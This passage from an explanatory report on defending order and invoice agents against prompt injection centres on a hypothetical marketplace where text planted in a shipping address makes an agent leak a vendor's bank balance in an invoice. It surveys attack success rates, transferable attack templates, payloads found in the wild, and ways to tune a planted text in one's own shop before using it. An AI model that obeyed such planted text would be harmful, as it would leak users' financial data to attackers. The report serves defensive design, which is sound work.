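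The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks that had succeeded only against weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. One template, with small wording changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a model they have access to and use it on a platform whose model they don't know.

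These reruns also show how much a success rate depends on which attacks researchers count. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of all attempts in the competition succeeded, compared with 2.5% of the attacks in the rerun, which used only attacks that had already worked against at least one model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate against the same model on a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks.

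### The developers' own figures

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model, which describes how they tested it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported Claude Opus 5's results on a newer benchmark from Gray Swan. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, some involving stolen data or unintended payments, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models.

A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper version. Anthropic also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns against comparing it directly with the other models, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini.

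Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison. It tested its own models without extra safeguards. It tested the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so that part of the set-up didn't favour Claude. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model was its most robust so far on the same benchmark.

These figures are hard to compare with those from other companies. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that they report different tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used an internal evaluation of *connectors*, the links between a model and outside services. Google splits its safety reporting between a model card and a separate report. A lower rate in one company's document may therefore reflect easier attacks as much as a safer model.

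### What training and filters contribute

Developers can train a model on tasks in which tool results contain planted commands, and reward it for finishing the user's task while ignoring those commands. This makes the model itself harder to redirect.

A filter is a separate safeguard that usually relies on a *classifier*, a program that scores text or a proposed action and blocks it if the score is too high. Anthropic's products use classifiers it calls *probes* to inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds a second classifier, which inspects the model's proposed tool calls. An attacker then has to get a command past the first classifier and the resulting action past the second.

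Anthropic measured how often attacks succeeded with and without these safeguards. The rates below are the percentage of all attempts that succeeded against models that reason before they answer. In the coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The browser test used attacks from professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios.

| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, with probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with auto mode |
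|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 29.7% | 0% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate without safeguards fell by a factor of more than 12 in coding and more than 8 in the browser. Changes to the model can therefore greatly reduce the success rate, though Anthropic doesn't say how much of this drop came from training against injection.

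A model's resistance to attacks in one setting doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another. Mythos 5 resisted attacks well in coding but badly in the browser, where it was about as easy to attack as the older Opus 4.8. A platform therefore can't assume that a model's attack success rate in coding will hold when the model handles orders and invoices.

The probes removed about two-thirds of the successful coding attacks on Opus 5 but made little difference to Mythos 5. Auto mode did far better in the browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* stresses that this result depends on auto mode. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, which they aren't, the result would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s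 Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) sensibly argues that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

Filters can also reduce the share of user tasks that agents complete, which Anthropic's injection results don't cover. When Zhang and colleagues added a classifier to their ten models, the average attack success rate fell from 40.35% to 28.69%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 56.5% to 48.91%. The tradeoff was particularly poor for GPT-5, whose attack success rate dropped by less than four percentage points while its task completion dropped by 14.

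One reason is that the classifier sometimes blocked a tool call the task needed. Attacks are also rare in ordinary business, so most flags can be false alarms. Suppose 10 of Quayside's next 100,000 orders contain planted text, and a filter catches nine in ten of those while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary orders. It will flag nine attacks and about 1,000 legitimate orders. Staff who review those flags will soon expect every one to be a false alarm.

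Legitimate messages also contain instructions. A buyer might ask the seller to leave out the receipt because the order is a gift, and the agent should pass that on. A filter that blocked every instruction would do well against AgentDojo's planted commands, but it would be useless in a shop because it would also block requests like this one. AgentDyn, a newer set of tests that *StepGuard* (2026) describes, includes helpful instructions from third parties in tasks such as shopping.

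### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

Testing a defence against a fixed list of known attacks shows only whether it stops those attacks. A real attacker who fails can look at what happened, change the text and try again, so the text that finally works is one the defence's designers never saw.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested published defences against attackers who adapted in this way. According to Dziemian and colleagues, adaptive attacks easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. Nasr and colleagues' study included a contest on AgentDojo's tasks, with ten models and five defences. Participants had to make the agent complete both the attacker's task and the user's, a stricter standard than the study applied to its automated attacks.

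Anthropic accepts the point and cites the same work. It has stopped reporting an older benchmark because its models scored at or near the maximum, and it warns that fixed sets of attacks can create a false sense of security. But its coding test is less adaptive than it first appears, because the automated attacker improved its attacks against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. If it had improved them against Opus 5 itself, it might have done better than 0.56%. Anthropic used to pay outside researchers to attack its latest model directly, but that programme wasn't ready for Opus 5 when the card came out.

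Anthropic also argues that its tests are harsher than reality in some ways, because real attackers don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. That is reasonable for an agent inside a company, but less reassuring for a marketplace that lets almost anyone open a shop. An attacker could register as a vendor on Quayside, buy their own lamps, plant text in the addresses and watch how the agent responds. They could repeat this until something worked, without touching another vendor's account, before placing orders with real targets.

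### How repeated attempts add up

The calculation for 100 planted orders with a 2% success rate works for other numbers too. If each order succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* orders succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the 2026 competition. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

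The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and the published results suggest that they aren't. The table compares the formula's predictions with what testers measured.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
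| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured figures are lower because successes cluster. Some scenarios are easy to break and others never break, so extra attempts often go to a scenario where nothing works. Anthropic's coding test shows the same pattern. With 200 attempts per scenario and a 0.56% success rate per attempt, about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have at least one success if attempts succeeded independently, but attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 13.

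Most attack texts fail, but one that has worked is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again on the same model at least half the time.

This changes what a 0.5% average means for Quayside. Suppose one planted text in 100 works half the time and the other 99 never work, for an average of 0.5%. An attacker who writes a different text for each of 200 vendors has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who copies a single text into all 200 orders has about a 1% chance, because the text is probably one of the 99 that never work. If it does work, about 100 vendors lose their bank details. The expected number of victims is one in both cases.

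An attacker who has already tested texts in their own shop would use only one that works, so their success rate could be 50% or more from the first real order. The 0.5% average would then be of little use to Quayside for estimating its losses.

Other features of an order system break the assumption. A planted order doesn't count as an attempt if no vendor lists it, and a vendor who lists orders every morning may cause the agent to read the same text several times. Quayside can also end a campaign early if it notices the first stolen invoice and searches its database for similar addresses.

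### Attempts found and losses confirmed

Laboratory success rates don't show how many people are trying these attacks. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint reported ten injections its researchers had found on public web pages. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes them as text hidden in ordinary pages for agents that visit to read.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten payloads, some of them fairly harmless. One told AI systems to credit a named consultant and recommend the consultant's services, and another told them not to answer questions about the page. Others tried to delete files or obtain a secret key. The most relevant to business agents contained a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and complete instructions for making the payment. Sewani thinks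 it was an attack meant for immediate use, since a probe wouldn't need such exact details.

Google has also looked for injections on the web and found pranks, attempts to manipulate search results, text meant to keep agents away from a page, and attempts to steal data or destroy files, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

These reports establish that people are planting such text, including text aimed at payments, but not that anyone has lost money to it. Forcepoint identifies no victim or completed payment. To confirm a loss, investigators would need a record of the payment and a log showing that the agent had read the page before making it.

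The ten examples are also a skewed sample. Many used stock phrases telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, which researchers can easily search for. Commands worded like ordinary business text, such as those Blue41's testers wrote, are harder to find.

Planted text is even harder to count in business records than on public web pages, which anyone can search. Only Quayside can search its order addresses, so the lack of public reports of stolen invoices is weak evidence that nobody has tried the shipping-address attack. A platform can look for signs of the attack by searching its stored addresses for text that no courier would need and checking its logs for invoices that no vendor requested.

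## How should order and invoice tools be designed?

Some attacks will get past even a resistant model, so Quayside needs tools that can do little harm when an attacker influences the calls. Amit concludes from the free flight on Varda that a language model should never be the final authority on a critical business decision, and that every back-end tool should validate its own inputs. Quayside can apply this by changing what its four tools accept, return and do.

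### The tools before and after

A tool's *signature* is its name and the arguments it accepts. Suppose the original `list_orders` also has an optional argument, `vendor_id`, which lets Quayside's support staff look up any vendor's orders. The model left it out when the lamp maker asked for recent orders. A question mark in the table marks an optional argument.

| Original signature | Result | New signature | Result |
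|---|---|---|---|
| `list_orders(limit, vendor_id?)` | buyer's name, shipping address, items, amount | `list_orders(limit)` | order number, date, items, amount, payment status |
| none | | `get_address(order_number)` | one address, in a checked format |
| `read_balance()` | balance, full bank account number | `read_balance()` | balance, last four digits of the account number |
| `create_invoice(recipient_email, items)` | a draft with the model's recipient, wording and prices | `draft_invoice(order_number)` | a draft that the server fills in |
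| `send_invoice(invoice_number)` | emails the invoice | none | the vendor sends drafts from Quayside's website |

The original invoice tool resembles PayPal's, in which the model also sets each item's quantity and unit price.

### Fewer functions and fewer fields

Removing `send_invoice` leaves the agent with one fewer function that an attacker can use. Splitting a tool helps in a similar way, because Quayside can withhold one part and keep the rest. Once addresses have their own tool, the model no longer reads them when a vendor asks what sold last week. The new `list_orders` also omits buyers' names, because buyers can type instructions in the name field as well as the address. It keeps the item names, which the vendor wrote.

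Some payment companies instead provide general tools that each cover many operations. Square's server has a single tool that can make any request to Square's services, including orders, invoices, bank accounts and payouts, according to Glama's *Square Model Context Protocol Server*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers. Removing that tool to prevent invoicing would also remove order lookups. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes two general tools, one for reading data and one for changing it. Stripe chose this design because two tools can cover much of its service without filling the model's context with descriptions. That is an advantage, but an operator can learn little from the list of tools about what the agent can do.

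Quayside can also limit what a tool returns. For example, a tool for merchants who use Visa's payment service masks the customer's details in its result, as the code in Glama's *create_invoice* shows. The new `draft_invoice` should return only the draft's number and total, because returning the whole invoice would put the buyer's name and address back in the context.

### Arguments that can't carry a message

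Any value the model chooses can carry information to whoever receives it. An item name is the easiest place to put a bank balance, but numbers work too. If the model sets the price, it can bill the attacker $8,412.60 for one lamp, and the attacker learns that the balance is $8,412.60. In the Visa tool, the model also chooses the invoice number, which can have up to 19 letters and digits, enough for a typical British or American account number.

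Invoices usually have several free-text fields besides the item names. Stripe's have a description, a footer and custom fields, and the sample in PayPal's *Integrate invoicing* has a note, terms, a memo and a reference. Removing free text from the item names achieves very little if the designer leaves it in the memo.

The new tool therefore accepts only an order number. Quayside's server looks up the order, takes the recipient, items and amount from it, and adds wording from a fixed template.

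An attacker could still try to leak information through the choice of orders to invoice. For example, an attacker who has placed ten orders with the lamp maker could plant text that tells the model which of the ten to invoice. This choice can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases. A balance of up to $99,999.99 has ten million possible values, so the attacker would learn only a rough range, and only if the lamp maker sent the draft invoices.

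### Checks and limits on the server

When the model calls `draft_invoice`, Quayside's server runs checks like these:

```
order = find_order(order_number)
if order is missing or order.vendor != login.vendor: refuse
if order already has an invoice: refuse
if drafts_today(login.vendor) >= 100: refuse
save_draft(order.buyer_email, order.items, order.total)
```

The second line is the ownership check that FinBot's delete tool lacked. It compares the order's vendor with the vendor who logged in, and the model can't change either. The refusal is the same whether the order is missing or belongs to someone else, so a dishonest vendor can't use it to find out which order numbers exist.

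Checking a tool's input by itself wouldn't stop a request for a competitor's order, because the order number has the same format as the vendor's own. Unit 42 recommends that tools check the type, format and range of every input, which would stop a negative quantity or a piece of database code. But it also notes that a request for another user's transaction contains nothing that looks malicious.

Real payment tools also don't rely on the model to identify the business. The Visa tool reads the merchant's identifier from its configuration, and Stripe's server normally uses the account behind the login or key. When Stripe serves a platform like Quayside, whose agents work for many businesses, the platform's software names the business in a request header, which is separate from the tool's arguments.

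The last two refusals enforce numeric limits. OWASP recommends capping how often an agent can call a tool and flagging repeated calls within a short time. Quayside has to apply its limits across calls, because Tenable's travel agent got around a limit of one reservation per call by calling the tool three times.

Limits on value matter less for Quayside's invoices, because the amount comes from the order, but they would matter a great deal if Quayside added refunds. PayPal's refund tool returns the full purchase price if the model omits the amount, so a platform that uses it may want its own software to refuse refunds above a set value.

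A limit also has to be in code that the model can't override. The Visa tool's description includes an instruction to keep the invoice description under about 50 characters, but the code that checks the arguments accepts text of any length. Visa's servers may enforce the limit later. If they don't, a model following planted text can exceed it.

### Why the result should be a draft

PayPal explains that a customer can't see a draft invoice. A business can cancel a sent invoice but not delete it. Cancelling doesn't remove the email already in the attacker's inbox, so the agent shouldn't be able to send invoices.

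Quayside's original `create_invoice` also produced a draft, but this gave no protection because the agent could send the draft with its next call. The agent no longer has `send_invoice`, so only the vendor can send the draft.

Drafts are also easy to correct. Stripe lets a business edit everything in a draft and locks the amounts only when someone finalises it. If the business hasn't chosen an invoice number, Stripe assigns one at that point. This is useful because many countries require invoice numbers to run in sequence or without gaps. If planted text made an agent create fifty drafts, the vendor could delete them without leaving gaps in the numbering.

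Operators need to check that nothing else sends the draft invoices. Stripe has a setting that finalises drafts automatically, and operators who want a person to review them first have to turn it off.

### The shipping-address attack against each change

To see which changes matter, suppose Quayside makes only one at a time and the model follows the planted text completely. In the original attack, the model reads the address, calls `read_balance`, puts the results in an item name and sends the invoice to the attacker.

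| The only change | Does it stop the leak? |
|---|---|
| The vendor's identity comes from the login | No. The lamp maker is logged in, and the agent reads only the lamp maker's records. |
| The server checks who owns the order | No. The planted order belongs to the lamp maker. |
| The server limits the number of invoices | No. The attacker needs only one. |
| `list_orders` omits names and addresses | Yes, unless the lamp maker asks for addresses. |
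| Addresses must pass a format check | Sometimes, depending on the check. |
| `read_balance` hides most of the account number | Partly. The balance still leaks. |
| The invoice goes only to the order's buyer | No. The attacker is the buyer. |
| The server supplies all wording and amounts | Yes. |
| The agent can't send invoices | Yes, unless the lamp maker sends the draft without noticing what is in it. |

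Having the server send each invoice to the email address on the order does not prevent the leak if the model can still write the item names. The planted order has the attacker's address on it, so the server correctly sends the attacker an invoice with the balance in an item name.

A fixed recipient is still worth having because it would prevent attacks like Zenity's, in which the agent emailed customer records to an address supplied by a stranger. It also forces the attacker to leave a working email address with the order, which gives investigators a lead.

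If the server supplies the wording and amounts, the attacker gets an invoice for one cheap lamp, containing only the item and price they already knew. The lamp maker may be puzzled by the extra invoice, but no financial data has leaked.

The fix works only under two conditions. First, the template must not print the vendor's account number, because every buyer would receive it. PayPal's invoices don't need an account number because they give the customer a secure payment link. Second, the agent must have no other way to send data out. If Quayside later added a tool for writing to buyers, or let the agent's answers load pictures from any website, the agent could leak the balance that way instead.

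### What a format check on addresses misses

In the strictest check, the buyer picks an address from a postal register and Quayside stores the register's entry, so the address the model reads contains no text written by the buyer. This works well where the register is complete, but new buildings and many flats are missing from registers, and some countries don't have a usable one.

A looser check of what the buyer typed might require a real postcode, limit each line to 40 characters and allow only letters, digits and common punctuation. This would catch database code but could miss instructions in plain English, which also consist of letters and spaces. Matching the postcode confirms only one line of the address. The second line is particularly hard to check because it holds the names of buildings, companies and houses, which can be almost anything.

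Limiting the length of each line makes an attack harder, but an attacker can spread the instructions over several lines or orders, and the model may read them all together. Stricter rules soon cause problems for honest buyers. For example, a ban on exclamation marks would reject addresses in Westward Ho!, a village in Devon.

If the check runs only at checkout, it misses old orders, orders imported from another shop system and addresses that buyers edit later. `get_address` should therefore repeat the check each time it reads a record, and return a fixed message such as "address needs review" if the record fails.

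The model often doesn't need the address. Quayside's website can get it from the database and show it to the lamp maker beside the agent's answer, without passing it to the model.

### What payment companies let operators switch off

Payment companies' public documentation shows that an operator can get some of this design from settings alone. Nothing links PayPal, Visa, Square or Stripe to the unnamed financial service in CyberArk's demonstration.

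PayPal's toolkit lets developers turn each action on or off separately. The sample configuration in Glama's *PayPal Agent Toolkit* has separate settings for creating, listing and sending invoices. In a different sample, PayPal turns on only three actions, all for orders. An agent's access token also determines which tools it can see and use, according to PayPal's *Available tools*.

An operator could therefore turn on invoice creation and leave sending off, so that the agent could only create drafts. That would be a large improvement on the sample that turns on every tool. But these switches control whole actions and don't restrict their arguments, so `create_invoice` would still take the recipient, item names and prices from the model. To get Quayside's `draft_invoice`, a developer would have to write a small tool that accepts an order number and passes the remaining invoice details to PayPal's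 service.

Visa's toolkit also has a switch for each action. *Introduction to the Visa Acceptance Agent Toolkit*, from Visa's payment-services company Cybersource, describes the toolkit as a pilot. Cybersource's sample code turns on every invoicing and payment-link tool, though in a test environment. Turning off the tool that sends invoices wouldn't stop the agent from sending them, because the tool that creates an invoice can also send it immediately. The model fills in the argument that controls this, and if the argument is missing, the code sends the invoice.

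Square documents a much less selective control, a single setting that makes its server read-only. This setting prevents attackers from using the agent to create invoices, but also prevents the vendor from doing so.

Stripe limits what an agent can do mainly through the API key. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that anyone with a full secret key can do anything in the account, while a restricted key allows only the operations the business chooses. Stripe announced that its MCP server would stop accepting full-access keys in December 2026. This is a sensible default because the two general tools look the same to the model whatever the key allows.

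Stripe also marks refunds and outgoing transfers as actions that need a person's confirmation. It doesn't mark creating or finalising an invoice this way, although a business's own rules may add that requirement. The distinction makes sense if the danger is losing money, but it wouldn't help against the shipping-address attack, in which no money moves and the invoice only carries data.

### What the safer tools cost

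The new invoice tool, `draft_invoice`, can bill only for orders that Quayside already has on record. PayPal's sample request for its own tool is for an invoice for two hours of consulting at $150 an hour, which `draft_invoice` couldn't produce because there is no order to look up. It would also fail on a deposit, a negotiated discount or one invoice covering several orders. Vendors couldn't create invoices in bulk from their own files, as PayPal allows, unless the sales were already in Quayside's database.

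Quayside can restore some of this with fixed choices. A vendor could save twenty standard notes on the website, and the agent could pick one by number. A buyer might learn something from the choice, but twenty options are far too few to convey an account number. Discounts could work the same way, with the server calculating the new total.

But each added tool needs its own code, description and tests. Arcade's *SquareUp API*, the documentation for a toolkit that splits Square's services into separate tools, lists 286 tools. Few companies would want to maintain that many, or to load all the descriptions into a model's context. Quayside avoids the problem by building narrow tools only for vendors' most common requests. It still has four tools after the redesign.

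Quayside's vendors have to fill in by hand, on the website, any invoice that doesn't fit the template. If they issue 2,000 invoices a week and 5% don't fit, filling in those 100 at three minutes each takes five hours a week across all vendors. This work would take much longer on a platform for builders or consultants, where almost every invoice is different, and such a platform may decide that an agent with narrow tools isn't worth offering.

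Withholding addresses is a smaller inconvenience. The lamp maker can no longer ask which orders are going to Scotland, unless the server works out the region from the postcode and returns only the region.

Vendors will probably also ask for a free-text note on the agent's invoices, since PayPal and Stripe both offer one. Letting the model write the note would make the leak possible again. The vendor can safely type it on the website after the agent drafts the invoice.

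## How can permissions and approvals be tied to the task?

In CyberArk's demonstration, a financial service's agent needed its invoice tool when a vendor wanted an invoice, but not when a vendor only wanted a list of orders. Removing the tool would have stopped the agent from doing half its job, but keeping it always available let an attacker use it through planted text. *Task-scoped authority* avoids this choice by granting only the permissions the current request needs and removing them when the request ends.

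### A credential for one request

OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies describes a common method. A request creates a task, which software records as a token tied to the person who asked and the agent doing the work. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each limited to a particular service and action. *Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, from the login and access software company Auth0, describes how to get a similar result with a database of permissions. The agent starts with none, and the application adds those the task needs and deletes them when the task ends.

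Suppose Quayside still has its original four tools and adopts this design:

1. The lamp maker types "list my recent orders". Quayside's application creates a task and records one permitted action, reading the lamp maker's orders.
2. The application exchanges the task's token for a credential that works only with the order service and expires after five minutes.
3. `list_orders` returns the orders, including the one with instructions in its address. The model follows them and calls `create_invoice`.
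4. The application passes the call to the invoice service with the only credential it has. The invoice service finds no permission to create invoices and refuses.
5. The model receives the refusal as the tool's result and can still give the lamp maker the list. The application then closes the task.

The planted text still fools the model, but no invoice goes out. The application should keep the credential out of the model's context so that planted text can't make the model reveal it. Its short lifetime limits how long the credential is useful if stolen. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may not cancel credentials that other services already hold, so operators need a way to revoke those too.

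Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested whether a model can be fooled without causing harm. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. After each model read the planted text, Hagverdiyev recorded its next tool call and submitted the identical call under a broad credential and under three task-scoped ones. Depending on the model, 8.9% to 37.8% of the decisions led to a harmful action under the broad credential, and none did under the scoped ones.

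Hagverdiyev defined a harmful action as one outside the task's authority, so any working check would have produced the result of zero harmful actions. The more useful result is that the scoped credentials never blocked a permitted call. After a refusal, the models' next action was safe between 54% and 100% of the time, though Hagverdiyev didn't check whether they finished the user's task.

### When the request needs both permissions

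Now suppose the lamp maker types "list my orders and invoice the unpaid ones". This task requires the agent to read orders and to create and send invoices. If the planted order is unpaid, the task also includes invoicing the attacker.

The credential would still stop the agent from calling `read_balance`, so Quayside's balances would be safe. But the financial service's invoice tool may have supplied the bank details itself, in which case CyberArk's attack would work as before. At Quayside, the planted text could also make the agent copy other buyers' names and addresses into the attacker's invoice. Every call would be within the task's permissions, so only a narrower tool, such as one that accepts just an order number, would prevent the leak.

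*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares each tool call with the task's declared purpose. The system also forbids certain combinations of actions within a session, such as reading private data and then sending something outside. To test it, the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's tool call directly into 609 combinations of user task and attack from AgentDojo. Only 18 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, so the rules couldn't distinguish the two. The other four succeeded because the researchers hadn't forbidden the combination of reading and deleting.

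A ban on reading private data and then sending messages would also block the lamp maker's second request, to read orders and email buyers. The system can lift a ban when the declared purpose requires both actions, but that task then loses the protection. The rules also blocked some legitimate work in the banking tests, where the share of user tasks completed fell from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% when the researchers simulated a person approving the calls that required it.

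OpenAI describes a similar problem with a hypothetical invoice agent that tries to renew a lapsing subscription, because paying suppliers is the agent's job. OpenAI says an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, while conventional software would stop because the renewal matches none of its rules. OpenAI recommends letting the agent pay approved invoices but requiring separate approval for new commitments.

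OpenAI suggests comparing designs by an agent's *maximum completed effect*, the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For Quayside's original agent, that was an emailed invoice containing a vendor's bank details, even if the vendor had only asked for a list. With task-scoped authority, an agent asked for a list can at most read orders and give a misleading answer. An agent asked to invoice unpaid orders can still email private data to a stranger, unless it can only draft invoices and the vendor has to send them.

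Microsoft recommends "least agency, not just least privilege". Least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency also limits what it can do without asking. In Microsoft's invoice pattern, the analyst was entitled to see all thirty invoices, so permissions based on the analyst's job would not have stopped the leak. Limiting the task to the one supplier the analyst asked about would have stopped it. Microsoft also advises requiring human approval for high-impact actions such as sharing data externally.

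### Rules for each tool call

A credential may let an agent create invoices without restricting the values in each call, such as the recipient. Some research systems restrict those values too. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's request into a list of rules, and ordinary software then blocks any tool call that no rule allows. For the lamp maker's first request, the list might have a single rule that allows `list_orders` for up to 20 orders.

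Some tasks need different rules once they are under way. If the lamp maker wants to invoice unpaid orders, the agent can't know the buyers' email addresses until it has read the orders. Progent's model can therefore propose new rules after each tool result. This is risky because the result may contain planted text, so the software treats additions and restrictions differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the current rules *P* allow. The software accepts new rules *P*′ automatically only if

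*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new rules must not allow any call that the old ones blocked. A solver, a program that answers such logical questions exactly, checks this. Restricting invoices to buyers with unpaid orders would pass, but adding `read_balance` would fail and need approval from a person or through settings the operator chose in advance.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In that test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion of the rules to imitate a careless user. The rate was 2.5% when they instead froze the first set of rules, and zero when a person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to review.

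*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a 3.82% attack success rate for an adapted version of Progent on the same benchmark. AgentDojo's developers had tested a much simpler method, a filter in which a model picks the tools a task needs before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the results on 76 tasks and finds that 6.5% of attacks succeeded and that the filter did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed. Such a filter would be enough for a request to list orders, because it would leave out the invoice tool, but it would not restrict who gets an invoice when the task needs one.

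All these figures come from fixed attacks, so they understate what a persistent attacker can do. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a small test with attacks that adapted to the defence. Its system derives permissions only from the logged-in user's request, so text from a tool or from the model can't add any. It also checks the effects of each call just before it runs. All 30 attacks that aimed at actions outside the request's authority failed. Across eight benchmarks, the system reduced the share of tasks completed by at most three percentage points. However, Li and colleagues proved their security guarantees for a strict version of the system and ran their experiments on a looser one, which can restore some calls that the strict version would block.

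Rules about tool calls can't stop an attack that stays within them. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to favour one product among several valid choices. Progent also doesn't control what the agent writes to its user, so it wouldn't have stopped the phishing message in Blue41's bank demonstration.

### Who writes the rules, and when?

The quality of the rules affects how many attacks succeed. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports tests in which no attacks succeeded when the researchers supplied ideal rules, even if the attacker could watch the agent and revise the planted text. When a language model chose the rules, attackers who adapted in this way succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios but in none of the three other settings.

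*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that using the same model to do the work and to decide what it may do is circular, because text that manipulates the model could also manipulate its permissions. Setting the rules before the model reads anything from outside helps. Progent writes its first rules from only the user's request and the list of available tools. Text planted in order records can't influence those rules, but a poisoned tool description might, since Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls what tools return and not how they are described.

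Alternatively, the operator's developers could write a permission template for each common kind of task, such as listing orders, invoicing or checking a balance. This would suit Quayside because most vendors ask for the same few things. A model would only have to match the vendor's request to a template, before any order records enter its context. If it chose the wrong template, the agent would still get permissions that a developer had reviewed. For unusual requests, a person would need to approve new permissions, or the agent would have to decline.

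Another option is for each service to check the agent's calls against the user's task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a design in which a service receives the user's stated task, uses its own language model to work out which calls the task implies, and rejects any others. The service doesn't have to trust the agent. But the design assumes that the task is unambiguous and that the user reviewed it carefully, which is a lot to expect of someone typing a quick request.

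*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes dividing authority by field, so that text in a document can't set a destination or widen access just because the agent needs to read that document. For an invoice, an order record might supply the items, while only the user or the platform's software could set the recipient.

None of these methods restrains a dishonest vendor, because they derive the rules from the vendor's own request. A request for a competitor's orders might produce a rule that allows access to them. Quayside would still need its ownership check, which applies to every task. Progent supports fixed rules of this sort, which the operator writes and no request can override.

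Per-task permissions are also hard to apply to scheduled work. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists granting permissions per task and revoking them afterwards as an open problem, partly because agents are so useful for recurring jobs. A vendor who wants invoices to go out every morning won't be there to make each request. Quayside would have to store a standing permission with its own limits, which would give an attacker a predictable opportunity.

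### What an approval screen has to show

When rules can't settle whether an action is acceptable, the agent can ask a person. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual approval request is inadequate. In its example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

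The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
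| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's instruction, named the exact file and recipient, and stated that the file contained raw invoice rows. It linked this statement to the recorded steps so the volunteer could check it. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points and its 95% interval included zero.

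Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The screen also can't show a consequence that the software fails to detect. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations.

The details on an approval screen should come from the call that will run. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a browsing agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page's "Save draft" button instead sends 5,000 to an attacker. The user approves a confirmation that copies the button's label because it looks right, whereas one built from the underlying form would show a transfer, the attacker's address and the amount.

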